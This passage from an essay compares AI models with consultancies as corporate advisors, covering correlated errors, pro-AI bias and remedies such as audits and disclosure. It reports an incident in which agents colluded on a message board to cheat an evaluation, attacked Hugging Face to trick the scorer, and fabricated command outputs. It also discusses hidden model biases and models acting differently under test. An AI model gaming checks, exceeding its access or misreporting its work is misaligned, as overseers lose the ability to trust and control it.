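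There is some evidence that different models give different advice. In *Can LLMs Be CEOs?* (Dai, Peng and colleagues, 2026), five models, most of them small, played a chief executive who moves capital between business units after hearing conflicting advice from four colleagues. In the scenarios with the most conflict, the models' average scores ranged from 39 to 87. Scores that far apart mean the models proposed different plans, but each model attempted each scenario only once, so chance may explain some of the gap. Park's models also differed under pressure. In dilemmas about the welfare of third parties, GPT's usual answer changed in 78% of cases and Claude's in 11%.

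Some of the evidence that different models give similar answers is also disputed. *Artificial Hivemind* (2025) compared models' answers to open-ended requests and found average similarities of 71% to 82% on a measure of how close two texts are in meaning. *How Strong Is the Evidence for the Artificial Hivemind?* (2026) objects that the original paper's baseline was answers to different requests, which are bound to be less similar. A fairer baseline is answers to the same request that express different ideas. Models' answers still passed a high similarity threshold two to three times as often as this baseline, so the objection weakens the original finding but does not refute it.

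Comparing models' decisions would be more useful than comparing their texts. *How Well Can AI Do Strategy?* (Allen and McDonald, 2026) tested 34 models on a business-school simulation in which the player must balance short-term profit against investment in a new technology. Researchers could use the same simulation to measure how often different models make the same bad investment.

Two companies also rarely ask exactly the same question. One may say it is short of cash and the other that it is short of engineers, and each can give the model its own sales records. *Mean Articulation Machines* argues that language models do best at strategic tasks that depend on well-established, widely available knowledge. A company's rivals can get that kind of advice too, so private data should matter most to a company that wants an advantage over them.

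Different prompts may not be enough to give firms different advice. *IDEAFix* (2026) found that certain briefs, keywords and ways of prompting made individual ideas more novel, but that solutions from different models remained similar and leaned heavily towards digital technology. If a shoe company and a hospital both asked how to grow, an AI advisor might tell each to build an app.

Models' answers vary by chance as well. In *AI Financial Advice* (2026), different models gave similar patterns of advice, but the recommendations changed when the researchers repeated the same query, mostly because the model wrote new advice each time. This kind of variation lowers r. Suppose a model answers question q wrongly with probability p(q), and its average error rate is p. For two companies that ask the same question separately,

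r = Var[p(q)] / [p(1 − p)],

where Var is the variance across questions. If the model is always wrong on a tenth of questions and always right on the rest, r is 1. If it is wrong 70% of the time on that tenth and 3.3% of the time on the rest, the average error rate is still 10% but r falls to 0.44. The companies' errors coincide less, though neither gets better advice.

### What a second opinion is worth

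A second opinion from a consultancy may cost hundreds of thousands of euros, while one from another model costs almost nothing. Suppose two models each answer 80% of four-option questions correctly. If their mistakes are independent, matching answers are right 98% of the time. Now suppose they are both wrong on 12% of questions instead of 4%, and give the same wrong answer in 60% of those cases, the rate Kim and colleagues found. Matching answers are then right 91% of the time. That is still much better than one model's 80%, but a client that assumed the models were independent would expect matching answers to be wrong one time in 50 rather than one in 11.

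Polling more models may help less than hoped. *Do Large Language Models Know Colombian Law?* (2026) reports that models that got a question wrong chose the same wrong answer 87% of the time on average. A majority vote of 15 models was right on 84.3% of questions, while the best single model was right on 90.5%. Weak models outvoting strong ones may explain part of this gap. But all 15 models were wrong on 1.6% of questions. If each were right only 60% of the time and their mistakes were independent, that would happen on about one question in a million.

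When models disagree on a question with a single right answer, a client can still learn that at least one of them is wrong. The client can then have someone assess the problem without seeing the models' recommendations.

### Advising and acting

Consultants usually leave the decision to the client, while a model can also carry out the decision, for example by setting prices or placing orders. *When Artificial Intelligence Does Strategy*, which considers an industry where every rival leaves its strategy to AI, says companies are already delegating parts of the work. *Can AI Do Strategy?*, the introduction to a journal's special issue, argues that AI should make strategy more effective without replacing human responsibility.

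Managers who check each recommendation will catch some mistakes, and different managers will catch different ones. Delegating decisions to the AI removes this source of variety and may also affect how companies compete. In *Strategic AI in Cournot Markets* (2026), GPT-4 decided how much five simulated companies would produce and invest. Average prices were 12% to 32% higher than if each company had chosen its most profitable output given what the others produced, and all five companies made a profit.

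The five companies did not behave identically even though they used the same model, so variety between clients does not necessarily protect their customers. GPT-4 is an old model and the market was simulated, so the effect could be much larger or smaller in a real industry. Competition law might not reach real companies that, like the Las Vegas hotels, had only chosen the same software.

### One model with one aim

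The people in a consultancy do not all want the same thing. Partners compete for clients, people in different offices quarrel, and some staff will object to a plan or report it. Anil Kumar sold his clients' secrets for his own benefit, and the partners who advised Purdue did not need the rest of McKinsey to share their aims. If McKinsey's leaders had wanted to secretly push every client in some direction, they would have had to recruit thousands of people and keep them all quiet.

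Copies of a language model are identical when they begin work. If training has given the model an aim its developer did not intend (AI researchers call such a model misaligned), every copy has that aim, and no copy needs to persuade the others to adopt it. A developer could also introduce a bias deliberately.

Even a very small bias could matter. Suppose a model that should be neutral between two equally good options recommends the one that makes a company more dependent on AI 52% of the time. A client with 100 such decisions would get 52 such recommendations on average, but an unbiased model would produce at least 52 about 38% of the time, so the client would have no reason to be suspicious. Across 10,000 such clients, the bias would change about 20,000 decisions.

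Nobody has shown that a model has pursued a hidden aim in its advice to executives. The closest evidence comes from AI agents that acted together in a test. In July 2026, OpenAI's agents broke into Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and data, during a cybersecurity evaluation. *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (Greenblatt, 2026) summarises the findings of two research organisations, METR and Redwood Research. After deciding that it could not solve its task legitimately, one agent set up a message board, and more than 50 agents posted on it within a few hours. About 1,200 agents eventually used the board to help each other cheat, and about 700 joined the attack on Hugging Face. The most common reason for joining the attack was to learn how the automatic scorer worked in order to trick it.

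The incident makes the fear somewhat more plausible, because it shows that many copies of a model can quickly adopt an aim its developer did not want. But the agents could talk to each other and had an obvious target, a high score. Advisors working for separate companies would normally have neither. The investigators also found that the agents rarely seemed motivated to deceive humans, which secretly biased advice would require. The behavior of the 700 agents is not evidence that executives are already getting such advice.

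Developers' influence over models' values is easier to observe. Park had the two versions of Llama rank five groups by priority in decisions such as cost cutting. The version without the extra training put shareholders first in 69% of its answers, while the version with it did so in 28%. The share of answers that put customers first rose from 8% to 42%. This change is not necessarily for the worse, but a company that uses such a model takes on priorities it did not choose and may not know about.

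### Profit, records and responsibility

An AI developer has a reason to encourage clients to use more AI, just as a consultancy has a reason to find another problem for the client to pay for. In *Pro-AI Bias in Large Language Models*, Trabelsi, Shaki and Kraus (2026) asked 11 models for ranked advice on what to invest in, what to study, which career to pursue and what kind of company to start. AI appeared in 75% of the five-item lists and usually ranked first when it did.

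No agreed figure exists for how often AI should appear, so the study also tested the models' salary estimates. Changing only a job's title to one related to AI raised the predicted salary by 10%, although the actual difference between matched jobs was less than 3%. All 11 models overestimated salaries more for AI jobs than for similar jobs outside AI.

This doesn't show a commercial motive. Anyone can download and run seven of the models, and the models may just reflect the enthusiasm for AI in their training text. For correlated influence, though, the motive matters less than the fact that every model leaned the same way. If thousands of founders followed this advice, too many of them might start AI companies, whichever model they had asked.

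AI advisors could leave much better records than consultancies do. McKinsey's advice to Enron is still mostly unknown, and a McKinsey partner deleted files about Purdue. By contrast, OpenAI gave METR and Redwood about 1,300 transcripts that included the agents' reasoning. But some agents had tried to tamper with the evidence. In more than 7% of the transcripts, agents had deliberately created false command outputs, though all those the investigators saw were easily noticed tests. A log of a manager's conversation with an AI advisor also won't show whether the manager followed the advice.

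Investigators can ask a model the same question again with one detail changed, which they can't do with a consultant. Park collected 4,000 answers from each model in this way. If the recommendation changes whenever the manager's stated preference does, the model is providing legitimation. If the recommendation stays the same, it depends more on the model than on the manager.

Responsibility is less clear with an AI advisor than with a consultancy. Park points out that managers remain responsible for their decisions, although the developer controls which recommendations the model is likely to make. McKinsey faced a criminal charge over its advice because its consultants knew about the abuse of OxyContin. A developer whose model gave a drugmaker the same sales plan might never have heard of the client, so proving that the developer knowingly helped would be harder. A company that consults a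 model directly also has no consultancy to ask for a refund, whereas the Australian government could ask Deloitte for one.

### Which remedies carry over

Outside review of sampled advice, like the review McKinsey accepted after the Purdue case, should work better for an AI advisor, because the reviewer can give the model invented cases and doesn't need clients' confidential reports. About 5,000 comparable decisions would give an 80% chance of detecting the 52% bias described above, and a reviewer could generate that many cheaply. However, a model might behave differently if it recognised a test, so the reviewer should also examine some real exchanges.

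The reviewer's independence would matter as much as it does for auditors. METR has asked AI companies to log misbehaviour systematically and investigate the most serious incidents, ideally with independent researchers, according to The Decoder's *After Hugging Face incident METR urges independent root cause investigations*. METR and Redwood took no payment from OpenAI for the Hugging Face investigation, but their agreement excluded questions such as whether OpenAI's safeguards worked, and OpenAI set the period they examined. By contrast, a government inspector chooses the expert who reviews McKinsey's health-care advice.

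Only some of consultancies' conflict-of-interest rules apply to an AI advisor. Consultancies use separate teams and waiting periods because consultants can't forget what they learned from a client's rival. A model normally retains nothing from a conversation unless someone stores it or uses it for training, so a developer can protect secrets by keeping each client's data separate and not training on it. Rules against trading on clients' secrets are still as necessary as they were for McKinsey's investment fund, because executives' questions may reveal a planned merger. These safeguards don't reduce the risk that many clients get the same bad advice, because they all use the same model.

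Disclosure would help researchers and regulators see how concentrated the advice is. Economists could study consulting in Belgium only because tax filings there recorded who had bought it. A rule could require large companies, or at least banks, to tell their regulator which model they rely on for important decisions. Developers could announce changes that affect business advice, such as a shift in how a model weighs shareholders against employees. However, the American rule on pay consultants suggests that disclosure may change how firms organise themselves without solving the problem.

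Using several advisors is worthwhile only if they make different mistakes, so a board should ask how often its second model has corrected the first. A company may also gain by using a different advisor from its rivals. Kim and colleagues describe a theoretical model by Raghavan in which a firm can do better with a less accurate language model if its competitors all use the most accurate one.

AI developers could also use a safeguard that consultancies never had. Before replacing an old model, a developer could give the new one to a random tenth of its business clients, with their consent, and compare their decisions with those of its other clients for a few months. This would show whether the new model was pushing companies toward similar decisions while most of them still used the old one. Decisions that take years to prove right or wrong would need a longer trial, and developers competing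 to release their latest model may be unwilling to wait.
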